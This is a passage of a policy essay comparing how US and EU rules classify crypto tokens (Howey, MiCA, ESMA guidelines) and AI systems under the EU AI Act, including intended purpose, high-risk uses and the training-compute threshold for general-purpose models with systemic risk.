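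Courts may also be less forgiving than the SEC. SG Ltd. ran a website that sold shares in imaginary companies and called it a game, but also told players that the price of one company's shares would keep rising. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Boston let the SEC's case against SG proceed, because calling something a game doesn't settle whether people are investing in it. A private plaintiff could make a similar argument against an issuer that carefully kept its statements vague, and the SEC's interpretation would not bind the judge.

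### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act's concept of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law. Article 3(12) defines it as the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Under Article 6, intended purpose decides whether a system falls under one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It also helps decide whether a system belongs to the other high-risk group, AI in regulated products, which covers only products that EU law requires an outside body to check.

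In product law, the maker's intended purpose can override the product's capabilities. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on ActiveTwo, a device from the Dutch company BioSemi that recorded electrical activity in the human brain. A competitor, Brain Products, wanted the courts to stop BioSemi selling it without certification as a medical device. BioSemi answered that it did not intend ActiveTwo for medical use. The Court held that a product needs no medical certification if its maker did not intend it for a medical purpose, even if a doctor might find it useful.

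That approach is difficult to apply to a chatbot that can both write recipes and rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, make the provider responsible for ambiguity. If the provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable.

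The draft also asks providers to describe unambiguously all the functions and contexts they intend. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or sales material encourage them. Any limit must be clear and consistent across all the documents. According to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a newsletter summary by datalawgy (2026), adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class either, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. So a provider that forbids customers from ranking applicants without human review has probably not excluded recruitment from the system's intended purpose.

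Article 25 of the EU AI Act shifts the provider's duties to an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. It does the same to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Whether the employer is responsible depends partly on how the original provider described the chatbot, because the employer changes the chatbot's purpose only if that purpose did not already include recruitment.

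| What the chatbot's provider tells customers | Is the chatbot high-risk under the draft? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| It works for any business task, and nothing excludes recruitment | Yes | The chatbot's provider |
| The terms forbid recruitment, but the sales pages show it scoring CVs | Yes | The chatbot's provider |
| Every document clearly excludes recruitment | No, until someone changes its purpose | The employer, under Article 25 |

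The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could complicate the last row. The May draft isn't final either. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July. The compliance software company Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, and the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist on its help-desk site, still refers to the draft.

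The guidelines won't be binding even when they are final. The law firm Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026), but the Court of Justice will have the last word. A provider could argue there that Article 3(12) concerns uses the provider has specified, and that the Commission is treating silence as a specification. The draft also has to distinguish intended uses from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as falling outside the intended purpose. The most natural way to do this is to count a foreseeable use as intended until the provider properly excludes it, and as misuse afterwards. That rule is workable, but it gives providers a great deal of control over classification through the uses they exclude.

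### Opposite answers to vagueness

Under the SEC's approach, a token issuer that says little about its plans tends to stay outside the securities laws. The European Commission, by contrast, places a provider that says little about its chatbot's limits in the high-risk class. The Commission's approach seems better suited to sellers that stay vague on purpose, because they bear the consequences when they could have been clear.

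The SEC couldn't simply copy this presumption. An AI provider can exclude recruitment in a sentence that gives customers useful information. If the SEC presumed that every vague token was an investment, issuers would all add a line saying that buyers should not expect profits, as Kik could have done. A narrower presumption might work, requiring a company that raises a large sum and keeps control of it to show that buyers weren't relying on its work. This would cover the second storage company but not the hobbyist.

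The Commission's approach also has a drawback, because it rewards providers for excluding high-risk uses that they expect to happen anyway. In *AI Act Update* (2026), written for the law firm Skadden, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues advise companies to check that their marketing and technical documents don't accidentally bring a system into the high-risk class. This is ordinary legal advice, and some of the results will be good, such as sales pages that stop recommending a chatbot for jobs it does badly. But a company can also follow the advice by deleting an honest account of what customers do with its product.

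Under Article 25, the original provider normally has to give the new provider the information and technical help it needs to comply, unless the original provider clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that uses the chatbot for hiring despite such an exclusion could then face all of a provider's duties with little information about how the chatbot works. Some responsibility is fair because the employer ignored the instructions, but applicants are no better off if responsibility passes to the party least able to find out why the software rejects them.

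National authorities should look at a provider's conduct as well as its documents. If a provider excludes recruitment in all its documents but knows that thousands of its business customers use the chatbot to sort CVs, and its sales staff help them do it, the exclusion does not sincerely describe the chatbot's purpose. The Commission's reference to the provider's "overall presentation" leaves room for this reading. An authority would find this harder to argue if the provider knew about the use but did nothing to encourage it.

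### Why purpose can sort uses but not models

The issuer partly creates a buyer's expectation of profit. If the storage company had sold its token as a prepaid voucher at a fixed price, with no talk of growth, fewer people would have bought it as an investment. Regulators are therefore right to study the marketing, which is both evidence of the expectation and one of its causes. The size of the fundraising and the issuer's own stake are also evidence.

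A model's capabilities, by contrast, don't depend on its marketing. A model that can find exploitable flaws in software can do so whether its provider sells it as a security tool or a homework helper. The provider can write a policy against hacking, but only honest customers will follow it.

EU law has relied on intended purpose to regulate dangerous machinery for decades. This works because most machines do roughly what their makers intend, so the purpose is a good guide to the danger. A regulator who knows that a lift carries people up and down can list most of the ways it might hurt someone. A regulator can't make a comparable list for a general-purpose model, because its developer trains it broadly and finds out much of what it can do only afterwards.

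Even for lifts, the AI Act doesn't rely on purpose alone. Software also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its maker intended. Simon and colleagues give an example from the Commission's draft, in which software controls how quickly a lift's doors close. Its purpose may be convenience, but a malfunction could injure someone. Software that only chooses the order in which the lift visits floors falls outside the class. This test of physical consequences is much closer than intended purpose to how a regulator should think about a model that could help an attacker.

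Marketing affects how much harm a model does because it affects who uses it. A company that advertises an "uncensored" assistant on criminal forums will attract more criminals than one that sells the same model to accountants. A regulator should therefore treat such statements as a reason for more concern about a model. Sellers' statements can't do much to reduce concern, because a respectable sales pitch doesn't remove any of the model's abilities and other people may obtain the model later.

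The EU's legislators later reached a similar position. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by levels of risk, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, Parliament and the Council then added the chapter on general-purpose models. This division is sensible because the rules on human oversight and record-keeping protect people from a particular use, so an authority can decide from intended purpose whether an employer's software needs them. The authority can't judge from intended purpose whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

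Capability rules could still give providers a reason to say less. Suppose a model entered the stricter class only when its provider published test results showing dangerous abilities. A provider that tested little would avoid the extra duties that a thorough, honest one would take on, just as the vague storage company avoids registration. This would be worse for hazardous models than for tokens, because the missing information could concern a danger to everyone. The class has to depend on something the provider can't change by keeping quiet, and the duty to test has to apply before anyone knows the results.

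## How the EU and US token taxonomies handle hybrids

Regulators can also sort tokens by the rights that holders get, which an issuer can't change just by being vague about its plans. The EU mostly works this way. But a developer can put several kinds of rights into one token, so that it both pays for a service and gives its holder a share of a company's income. Regulators call such tokens hybrids, and any taxonomy needs a rule for classifying them.

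### MiCA's order of questions

The exclusions and definitions in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), or MiCA, amount to a series of questions in which each answer decides whether the next question matters, though the regulation doesn't rank its classes in a single list.

| Question | Class | What the issuer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token a financial instrument, a deposit, an insurance or pension product, or something else listed in Article 2(4)? | Outside MiCA | Follow the ordinary law for that product, which for a share-like token offered to the public usually means publishing a prospectus |
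| Is it unique and not interchangeable with other tokens (Article 2(3))? | Outside MiCA | Nothing under MiCA |
| Does it purport to hold a stable value by tracking one official currency (Article 3(1)(7))? | E-money token | Be a bank or e-money institution, publish a white paper, redeem tokens at face value at any time and pay no interest (Articles 48 to 51) |
| Does it purport to hold a stable value by tracking anything else, such as gold or several currencies (Article 3(1)(6))? | Asset-referenced token | Obtain authorisation, hold a reserve, redeem tokens on request and pay no interest (Articles 16 to 40) |
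| None of these? | Ordinary token, including utility tokens | Notify the authority of a white paper and publish it, market the token fairly and usually let consumers withdraw within 14 days (Articles 4 to 14) |

MiCA's two stable-value classes depend on what the issuer claims, so a badly designed token still falls under them. Terraform's UST would have been an e-money token regardless of how its software tried to hold the price, and Terraform would have needed to become a bank or e-money institution and redeem every coin for a dollar.

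Under MiCA, a utility token is an ordinary token intended only to give access to a good or service supplied by its issuer. If the service already works, the issuer can offer the token without a white paper. If it doesn't, the issuer must publish one and can keep the offer open for at most 12 months. MiCA also requires no white paper for offers that raise up to €1 million in a year, offers to fewer than 150 people per member state, free tokens, or tokens that a network creates automatically to reward the people who maintain it. Offerors lose all these exemptions if they announce plans to seek a listing on a trading platform.

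A serial number is weak evidence that a token is unique, because software can give every token its own. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national securities regulators, therefore tells classifiers in its *Guidelines on the conditions and criteria for the qualification of crypto-assets* (2024) to look beyond the number and consider whether a token has a value of its own or mainly follows the price of others in its series. A digital picture may be unique, but if someone splits it into hundreds of identical tokens, those tokens probably aren't.

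### When a hybrid counts as a financial instrument

How MiCA treats a hybrid token depends mostly on the first question in its order, which is whether the token is a financial instrument. MiCA takes that definition from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, which gives a list and leaves each member state to write it into national law. Some states use a restrictive list of examples of transferable securities, and others define the concept. ESMA wrote its guidelines to bring these practices closer together, and they have applied since 18 May 2025, according to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

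Most hard cases concern transferable securities, the group that includes shares and bonds. ESMA says that a token belongs to this group only if it meets three conditions:

1. **It is not an instrument of payment.** ESMA means something that people use as a medium of exchange.
2. **It belongs to a class of securities.** One issuer must have created interchangeable units, and their rights must be equivalent to those of shares, bonds or similar instruments.
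3. **It is negotiable on the capital market.** The abstract possibility of a transfer is enough, even if nobody trades the token yet or holders can't sell for a few months.

Almost every token meets the negotiability condition, so classification usually depends on the holders' rights. The right to vote on directors or mergers resembles a shareholder's right, but the right to vote on software upgrades or network fees doesn't. Rights to regular interest and repayment of a loan make a token resemble a bond. Access to a service and discounts on future purchases don't resemble the rights of shareholders or bondholders.

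ESMA also says that an expectation of profit isn't enough to make a token a financial instrument, even when people buy it hoping its price will rise. This is the largest difference from the Howey test. Kik's sale of its token, Kin, met that test, but Kin gave holders no share of Kik's profits, so under ESMA's approach it would probably have been an ordinary MiCA token. Kik would have had to publish a white paper, but not a prospectus.

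Under ESMA's Guideline 9, authorities and companies should ask whether a hybrid token is a financial instrument before they consider any other class. If the token has the features of one, those features take precedence over its other uses. When ESMA consulted on this rule, several companies and trade groups objected that authorities should weigh a token's main use against its secondary ones, and some feared that the rule would bring almost every token under MiFID II. ESMA kept the rule but replied that it would apply only to tokens with the economic characteristics of financial instruments.

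ESMA was probably right to reject the main-use test. Under that test, a company could pay holders a share of its profits and escape securities law by adding enough games, discounts and chat rooms. Authorities would also have to measure how people used the token, and measure again as habits changed. But ESMA worded the guideline loosely, referring in one sentence to a token that "meets the criteria" and in the next to one that "displays features". If a single feature were enough, the objectors' fear would be justified. The better reading is that a hybrid must meet all the conditions for some kind of financial instrument to be classified as one, and that its other uses then make no difference.

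An instrument of payment can't be a transferable security, but ESMA recommends a case-by-case analysis for a token that is partly an instrument of payment and doesn't say which part should take precedence. The precedence rule therefore gives a clear answer for a storage token that pays dividends, but a much less clear one for a widely used currency that does.

### How issuers justify their own classification

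The company that offers a token, or seeks to list it, classifies it first. Under Article 8(4) of MiCA, it must send the national authority its white paper with an explanation of why the token is not a product excluded from MiCA, an e-money token or an asset-referenced token. A company applying to issue an asset-referenced token must instead supply a legal opinion that the token is neither an excluded product nor an e-money token.

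The EU's securities, banking and insurance supervisors wrote common templates for these documents. EIOPA's *Joint ESAs Guidelines regarding the regulatory classification of crypto-assets* (2024) also contain a standardised test, meant to lead companies and officials in different EU countries through the same analysis.

The national authority receives the white paper for an ordinary token at least 20 working days before publication but doesn't approve it. According to ESMA, the authority may challenge the classification before the offer or at any time afterwards. Companies asked ESMA to show how its criteria apply to real tokens, but it refused because the company and the national authority are responsible for classifying a particular token.

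Sending an explanation takes little effort, and it commits the issuer to its reasons while the issuer still knows more than anyone else about the token. An authority that later disagrees can point to the exact claim that was wrong. But the issuer chooses which facts to mention, and an authority with few staff may do little more than check that the template is filled in.

### The extra class for very large stable tokens

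MiCA also sorts stable-value tokens by size, because the failure of a very large one could harm people who never held it. The criteria are in ESMA's *Article 43 Classification of asset-referenced tokens as significant asset-referenced tokens*, an online copy of the provision. Three of them are numerical:

- more than 10 million holders;
- more than €5 billion in tokens issued, market value or reserves;
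- on average, more than 2.5 million transactions a day with a total value above €500 million.

The other four criteria are whether the issuer is a large online platform that the EU has designated a "gatekeeper", how significant its activities are internationally, how closely it is connected to the financial system, and whether it also issues another stable-value token and provides crypto services. A token becomes "significant" if it meets at least three of the seven criteria, either in the first report after authorisation or in two consecutive reports. The same criteria apply to e-money tokens. Under Article 44, a company applying to issue an asset-referenced token can ask for the status.

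The European Banking Authority (EBA) decides whether a token is significant. If an asset-referenced token is, the EBA takes over supervision of its issuer from the national authority within 20 working days. For e-money tokens, it takes over only part of the supervision. Article 45 requires issuers of significant tokens to pay their staff in ways that don't reward lax risk management, and to let competing custodians hold the tokens. They must also run stress tests and hold capital worth 3% of the reserve rather than 2%. The EBA reviews the classification every year and returns supervision to the national authority if a token no longer qualifies.

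### MiCA since the transitional period

The EU's rules for tokens have applied since 2024. The transitional period that ended on 1 July 2026 was for exchanges and other service providers that had been operating under national law. A week before it ended, Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026) warned that many firms without authorisation could leave the market. The warning did not concern misclassified tokens.

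Five months is too short to learn much about misclassification, and the older tokens haven't been fully tested. Platforms have until the end of 2027 to make sure that white papers exist for ordinary tokens that were already trading before 30 December 2024, so many of the best-known tokens may not yet have an official explanation of their class.

The most useful case so far involves Ethena, which issued a dollar-tracking token called USDe and applied to the German regulator BaFin for authorisation as the issuer of an asset-referenced token. Holders could lock up USDe and receive another token, sUSDe, which earned a return. In March 2025 BaFin stopped Ethena from offering USDe to the public because of serious defects in its application. BaFin also said it suspected that sUSDe was a security, which Ethena was offering without a prospectus. Ethena then closed its German business, so no court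 had to decide whether sUSDe was a security. The case shows how a company can split one product into a stable token and an income-paying token that may fall under different laws.

MiCA's classes also overlap in places despite their order. E-money tokens are legally electronic money, so an exchange that transfers them for customers may need a payments licence as well as a MiCA licence. In June 2025 the EBA advised national authorities to wait until March 2026 before enforcing the payments licence requirement.

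National differences are easier to document. ESMA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2026), dated 17 July, lists most authorities as following the guidelines on financial instruments. The main exceptions among EU members are these:

- Poland and Romania count as non-compliant by default, because neither has designated an authority.
- The Czech National Bank can't apply the parts on tokenised securities and fund units governed by Czech law, because the civil code defines securities too narrowly.
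- The National Bank of Slovakia can't classify any token issued under Slovak securities law as a transferable security, because that law doesn't allow tokenised ones.
- Latvia's central bank intends to comply once the necessary legal steps are complete.

Denmark complies, but its regulator says it will always make its own assessment and treat foreign classifications only as one input. So a company could issue a share-like token that is a security in Germany but can't be one under Slovak law. The Slovak version might end up in MiCA's ordinary class, but ESMA warns that a token outside other financial law doesn't automatically fall under MiCA.

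ESMA's stakeholder group wants either a single EU definition of a financial instrument or a power for ESMA to decide individual cases. ESMA replied that guidelines can't change MiFID II. In December 2025, the Commission proposed that ESMA directly supervise crypto service providers. This would put exchanges under one supervisor but would not by itself create a single definition.

### The SEC's five categories

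The US has no equivalent of MiCA's ordinary class. In their March 2026 interpretation, the SEC and CFTC sort tokens into five categories by their characteristics, uses and functions:

- Digital commodities get their value from a working network and from supply and demand. Bitcoin, Ether and XRP are examples.
- Digital collectibles include art, video-game items and meme coins such as WIF.
- Digital tools do something practical, as a ticket, a membership or an internet-style domain name does.
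- Stablecoins aim to hold a steady value. The GENIUS Act of 2025 says that payment stablecoins from licensed issuers are not securities, and it takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. Other stablecoins may be securities.
- Digital securities are securities in token form, such as tokenised shares.

Commodities, collectibles and tools are not themselves securities, and all three definitions rule out any right to a business's future income, profits or assets. The SEC also lists 18 tokens that it considers digital commodities. ESMA would not have published such a list. It helps exchanges immediately, but the SEC based each conclusion on the token's features at the time, so the list will get less reliable as networks change.

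The EU and US taxonomies differ even for simple tokens. WIF is a collectible in the US because people buy it for fun. In the EU it is an ordinary token, because its units are interchangeable and MiCA's exemption covers only unique tokens.

The SEC and CFTC concede that some tokens may fit none of the five categories and others more than one. Their example of a hybrid is the Fan Token, which supporters of a sports club can buy. They list it as a collectible but say it could also be a tool. The choice makes no difference, because neither is a security. When one of the possible categories is a security, the SEC gives that category precedence, so a digital security remains one even if it also provides non-financial benefits.

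Tokens that fit no category cause more trouble. A digital commodity needs a working network and a digital tool must perform some function, so a token for an unbuilt network seems to be neither. Many of the court cases concerned tokens at this stage. The SEC falls back on the Howey test for them, so an issuer that makes only vague promises may have no disclosure duty under securities law.

### One storage token under both schemes

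Suppose a company runs a working file-storage network and sells 10 million Attic tokens at €1 each. One token buys 100 gigabytes of storage for a year. The network collects €4 million in fees a year, and the company pays 10% of that to token holders, or 4 cents per token.

In the EU, the company starts with MiFID II. Attic is hardly an instrument of payment, because holders can spend it on only one company's service. Its units are interchangeable and transferable and have one issuer, so the remaining issue is whether a share of fees is equivalent to a shareholder's rights. The company can argue that it isn't, because Attic's holders can't vote and they share in revenue rather than profit. But ESMA says that utility tokens shouldn't provide financial returns comparable to dividends, and a regular payment that grows with the business looks very much like a dividend. Attic is probably a transferable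 security. It isn't a fund unit, because the company runs a commercial business and doesn't invest holders' money under an investment policy.

Under Guideline 9, the storage rights then make no difference. The company needs a prospectus or an exemption from the prospectus rules, and a platform licensed only under MiCA can't list Attic.

The SEC's scheme leads to the same result for different reasons. Because holders have a right to fees, Attic can't be a commodity, a collectible or a tool. It fits the SEC's description of a digital security, since holders receive payments from a central party that manages a business. The dispute over exchange sales that divided Judges Torres and Rakoff wouldn't arise.

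Small changes to Attic make the two schemes diverge:

| Design of the token | Probable EU class | Probable US treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays holders 10% of fees | Financial instrument | Digital security |
| The company spends 10% of fees buying Attic on the market and destroying it | Ordinary MiCA token | Not a digital security, but possibly sold subject to an investment contract |
| Storage only, on a working network | Utility token, with no white paper unless the company plans a listing | Digital tool or digital commodity |
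| Storage only, on a network that the company has yet to build | Utility token, with a white paper and an offer of up to 12 months | No clear category; an investment contract if the company promises specific work |

The buyback design is the most awkward for the EU. It uses the same €400,000 to benefit the same people, but through a higher token price instead of a payment. ESMA looks for rights, finds none, and doesn't count hopes of a higher price. A US court could look at the economic reality and ask whether buyers were relying on the company. A test based on rights is more predictable than Howey, but a competent lawyer can design around it more easily.

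Both schemes have trouble with automated payments. Suppose nobody controls the network and its software sends the fees to holders. Attic still isn't a digital commodity, because it pays an income, but it also lacks the central party that makes the payments in the SEC's description of a digital security. It could fit neither category, in which case a court would have to apply Howey directly. In the EU, a common issuer is part of ESMA's test for a class of securities, and a network without an owner may lack one.

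### Precedence, leftovers and reclassification in the AI Act

Any classification scheme that has to handle hybrids, including one for AI models, needs an order of precedence for things that fit several classes, a class for things that fit no other, and a way to reclassify things when the facts change.

The AI Act mostly avoids having to decide which category takes precedence, because its duties are cumulative. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk system and must also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine. Model providers' duties are cumulative too. ESMA couldn't take this approach with tokens, because MiCA and MiFID II are alternative regimes for the same product, and nobody would benefit from two overlapping prospectuses.

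When an exemption conflicts with a stricter class, the Act does give precedence to the more serious feature, as in ESMA's guideline. An open-weight model loses its exemption from documentation duties if it has systemic risk. For some of the listed high-risk uses, systems that perform only a narrow procedural task are exempt unless they profile people.

The AI Act's order of classification is weaker than MiCA's. MiCA starts with whether a token belongs in the strictest regime, while the AI Act starts with whether a model is general-purpose, since only general-purpose models can legally have systemic risk. A model trained only on genetic sequences that could help someone design a dangerous virus probably can't perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so it is excluded before anyone considers the danger. The AI Act's order has some justification, because general-purpose models spread through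 many products and most narrow biological models are ordinary scientific tools that don't need heavy rules. But narrowness is a poor reason to exclude a dangerous model. A tier meant to protect outsiders should start with the hazard, and it could still leave out most scientific models because they aren't hazardous.

The leftover classes differ too. Providers have no duties for AI systems outside the listed categories or for models that aren't general-purpose. General-purpose models outside the stricter class are closer to MiCA's ordinary tokens, because their providers must still document them. A mistake at the boundary of the stricter class is less damaging, since the authority knows that the model exists and has documentation to read.

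MiCA's explanation requirement is the part most worth copying. Under Article 6(4) of the AI Act, a provider that decides its listed system isn't high-risk must document its assessment and show it to authorities on request. Model providers have no matching duty to explain why a model falls outside the systemic-risk class. A developer with a model close to the boundary could send the Commission a few pages on its training compute, its test results and the dangerous abilities it looked for. This would be a very small burden for a large developer. The Commission would also need to check some of the explanations, because they wouldn't reveal careless testing.

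The AI Act allows systems and models to be reclassified. A change of purpose can make a system high-risk, national authorities can challenge a provider's view that its system isn't, and the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk and later reconsider. But the Act sets no schedule for reviewing a particular model's classification, whereas the EBA reviews significant tokens every year.

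One part of the EBA's procedure would be a mistake for models. A stable token already on the market has to meet the size criteria in two consecutive reports, so a brief surge in trading doesn't change its supervisor. Waiting is reasonable for tokens because they usually take time to grow large enough to threaten the financial system. But a model may have its most dangerous ability on the day of release, and a regulator who waited for a second report could be months too late.

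## How the EU AI Act picks out models with systemic risk

MiCA can single out a very large stable token only after the token has grown, because it uses criteria such as the number of holders and daily transactions. The AI Act relies mostly on the amount of computation used to train a model, which the developer can work out before training begins. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that computer chips perform. The provider adds up its FLOP and compares the total with a fixed threshold. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what to include is harder, and the threshold dates from 2023.

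### Whether a model is general-purpose

A provider first has to determine whether its model is general-purpose. Because the legal definition has no measurable threshold, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text (including code) or speech, or turn text into images or video.

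The figure is roughly the compute developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission compared it with eight real models of about that size, whose training took between 7.5×10²² and 6.5×10²³ FLOP. The Commission chose language because a model that can use language can also communicate, store knowledge and reason.

A model that passes the test still isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it fails the test. The Commission gives several examples of narrow models, all trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A speech transcriber passes the test because it generates text, but it isn't general-purpose if it does only transcription well. The Commission reasons the same way about models that read text aloud, compose songs from lyrics, sharpen images or fill in damaged parts of them. Models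 for playing chess or forecasting the weather fail the test because they generate none of the listed outputs.

Narrow biological models probably fall outside the class too, however dangerous they are. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 addressed that gap with a separate threshold. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

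### Entering the stricter class and contesting it

Article 51 places a model in the stricter class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission is supposed to specify benchmarks and other tools for judging this, but it does not appear to have adopted a legal act doing so yet. In practice, classification depends almost entirely on the Act's presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

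A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold. This period can begin before training does, because developers plan their computing months ahead. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the model's training compute before the main training run. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it.

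The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It might submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, along with the model's size, data and expected tools. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof and must comply with the stricter duties while it waits for a decision. It can't rely on its safeguards, which don't affect the classification. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

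The Commission can also designate a model that never crossed the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the dataset;
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences;
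- benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks and access to tools;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Under *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if it has new reasons.

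The last two criteria resemble MiCA's count of token holders. Under them, a popular model with unremarkable abilities could be labeled a systemic risk, on the grounds that a bias or fault in it would affect millions of people. That concern is reasonable, but it has little to do with the risk of a model helping attackers. A regulator that uses one label for both problems may ask the provider of a popular homework assistant to test for the wrong risks.

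The Act also compares models with "the most advanced models". The Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve, so a model could leave the class without becoming any less able to do harm. One reason to let the bar rise is that an attacker gains little from an older model if better ones are available, and another is that the authorities have limited staff. But the best models usually run on their developers' servers, behind safeguards, while an older model with open weights may have no lasting safeguards, so the tenth-best model could be more useful to a criminal than the best one.

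### Adding up the training compute

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute for the main training run, for later fine-tuning, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples written by a model), unless the data is publicly available. Providers can leave out compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments, and for training separate scoring models or a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one (distillation).

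There are two ways to estimate the figure. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed in use. The second works for many language models and starts from the design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

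Suppose a company builds a language model in three stages. The main run trains 33 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A larger model with 300 billion parameters then generates 5 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes only two operations per parameter for each token because the larger model is not being trained. Finally, 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips run reinforcement learning for about 23 days at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each.

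| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 33 billion × 20 trillion | 4×10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 300 billion × 5 trillion | 3×10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,000 chips × 2 million seconds × 989 trillion × 50% | 2×10²⁴ |
| Total | | 9×10²⁴ |

The total is 90% of the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply and the company has no duty to notify. But if the company uses another 2×10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning a few months after release, the total rises to 1.1×10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should keep counting compute throughout a model's life. A provider might dispute this, because the European Commission's edition of Recital 111 refers to methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment".

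The company could also lower the total by publishing the 5 trillion tokens. The 3×10²⁴ operations used to generate them would no longer count, leaving 6×10²⁴, although the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That is a fair reason when someone else generated the data, but a poor one when the company knows exactly how much compute it used. Discarding data would not lower the total, because the company would have to count the compute for all 5 trillion tokens even if it kept only 1 trillion.

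The compute used to train the larger model that wrote the material is a bigger omission. If that model was also trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, four times the company's reported total, and none of that counts toward the smaller model.

The guidelines also accept estimates that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. If a provider reports 9×10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3×10²⁴ to 1.17×10²⁵. An honest company can therefore exceed the threshold without knowing it, and a company that wants to stay below it has room to choose convenient assumptions, though it must write them down.

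A model below the compute threshold can still belong to the systemic-risk class, because the class depends on capabilities. It would join the class as soon as it matched the most advanced models. But until the Commission adopts other triggers, under the guidelines a company that built its own model has to notify only when the model crosses the compute threshold, so a model can be in the class while its provider has no duty to notify anyone.

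### How many models are over the line

In mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. It estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, used 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP and that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6×10²⁶, or 46 times the threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 such models in April 2025 and projected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Steady growth toward the median would mean about 65 models by now. The number could easily be higher, since the forecast is more than a year and a half old and covers only released models.

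The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Neither that list nor any record of a provider contesting its classification appears to be public. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model providers, reports in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since August 2025. It doesn't say how many have notified it, or which ones. Outsiders can't tell how strict the rebuttal procedure is, or whether anyone has used it.

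France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The independent experts who helped draft the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice for model providers also asked for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

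Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but sets no formula or date. In February 2026 an internal note put the threshold review among the year's priorities but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10²⁵, and no amendment appears to have followed.

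If the threshold were raised to 10²⁶, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above it among the 25 models on Epoch AI's list of 33 that have numerical estimates of training compute. Both of the listed models from the French company Mistral would drop out, as would GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best available in 2024. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether the class is meant to cover the few leading developers or everyone who can build what the leaders had two years ago.

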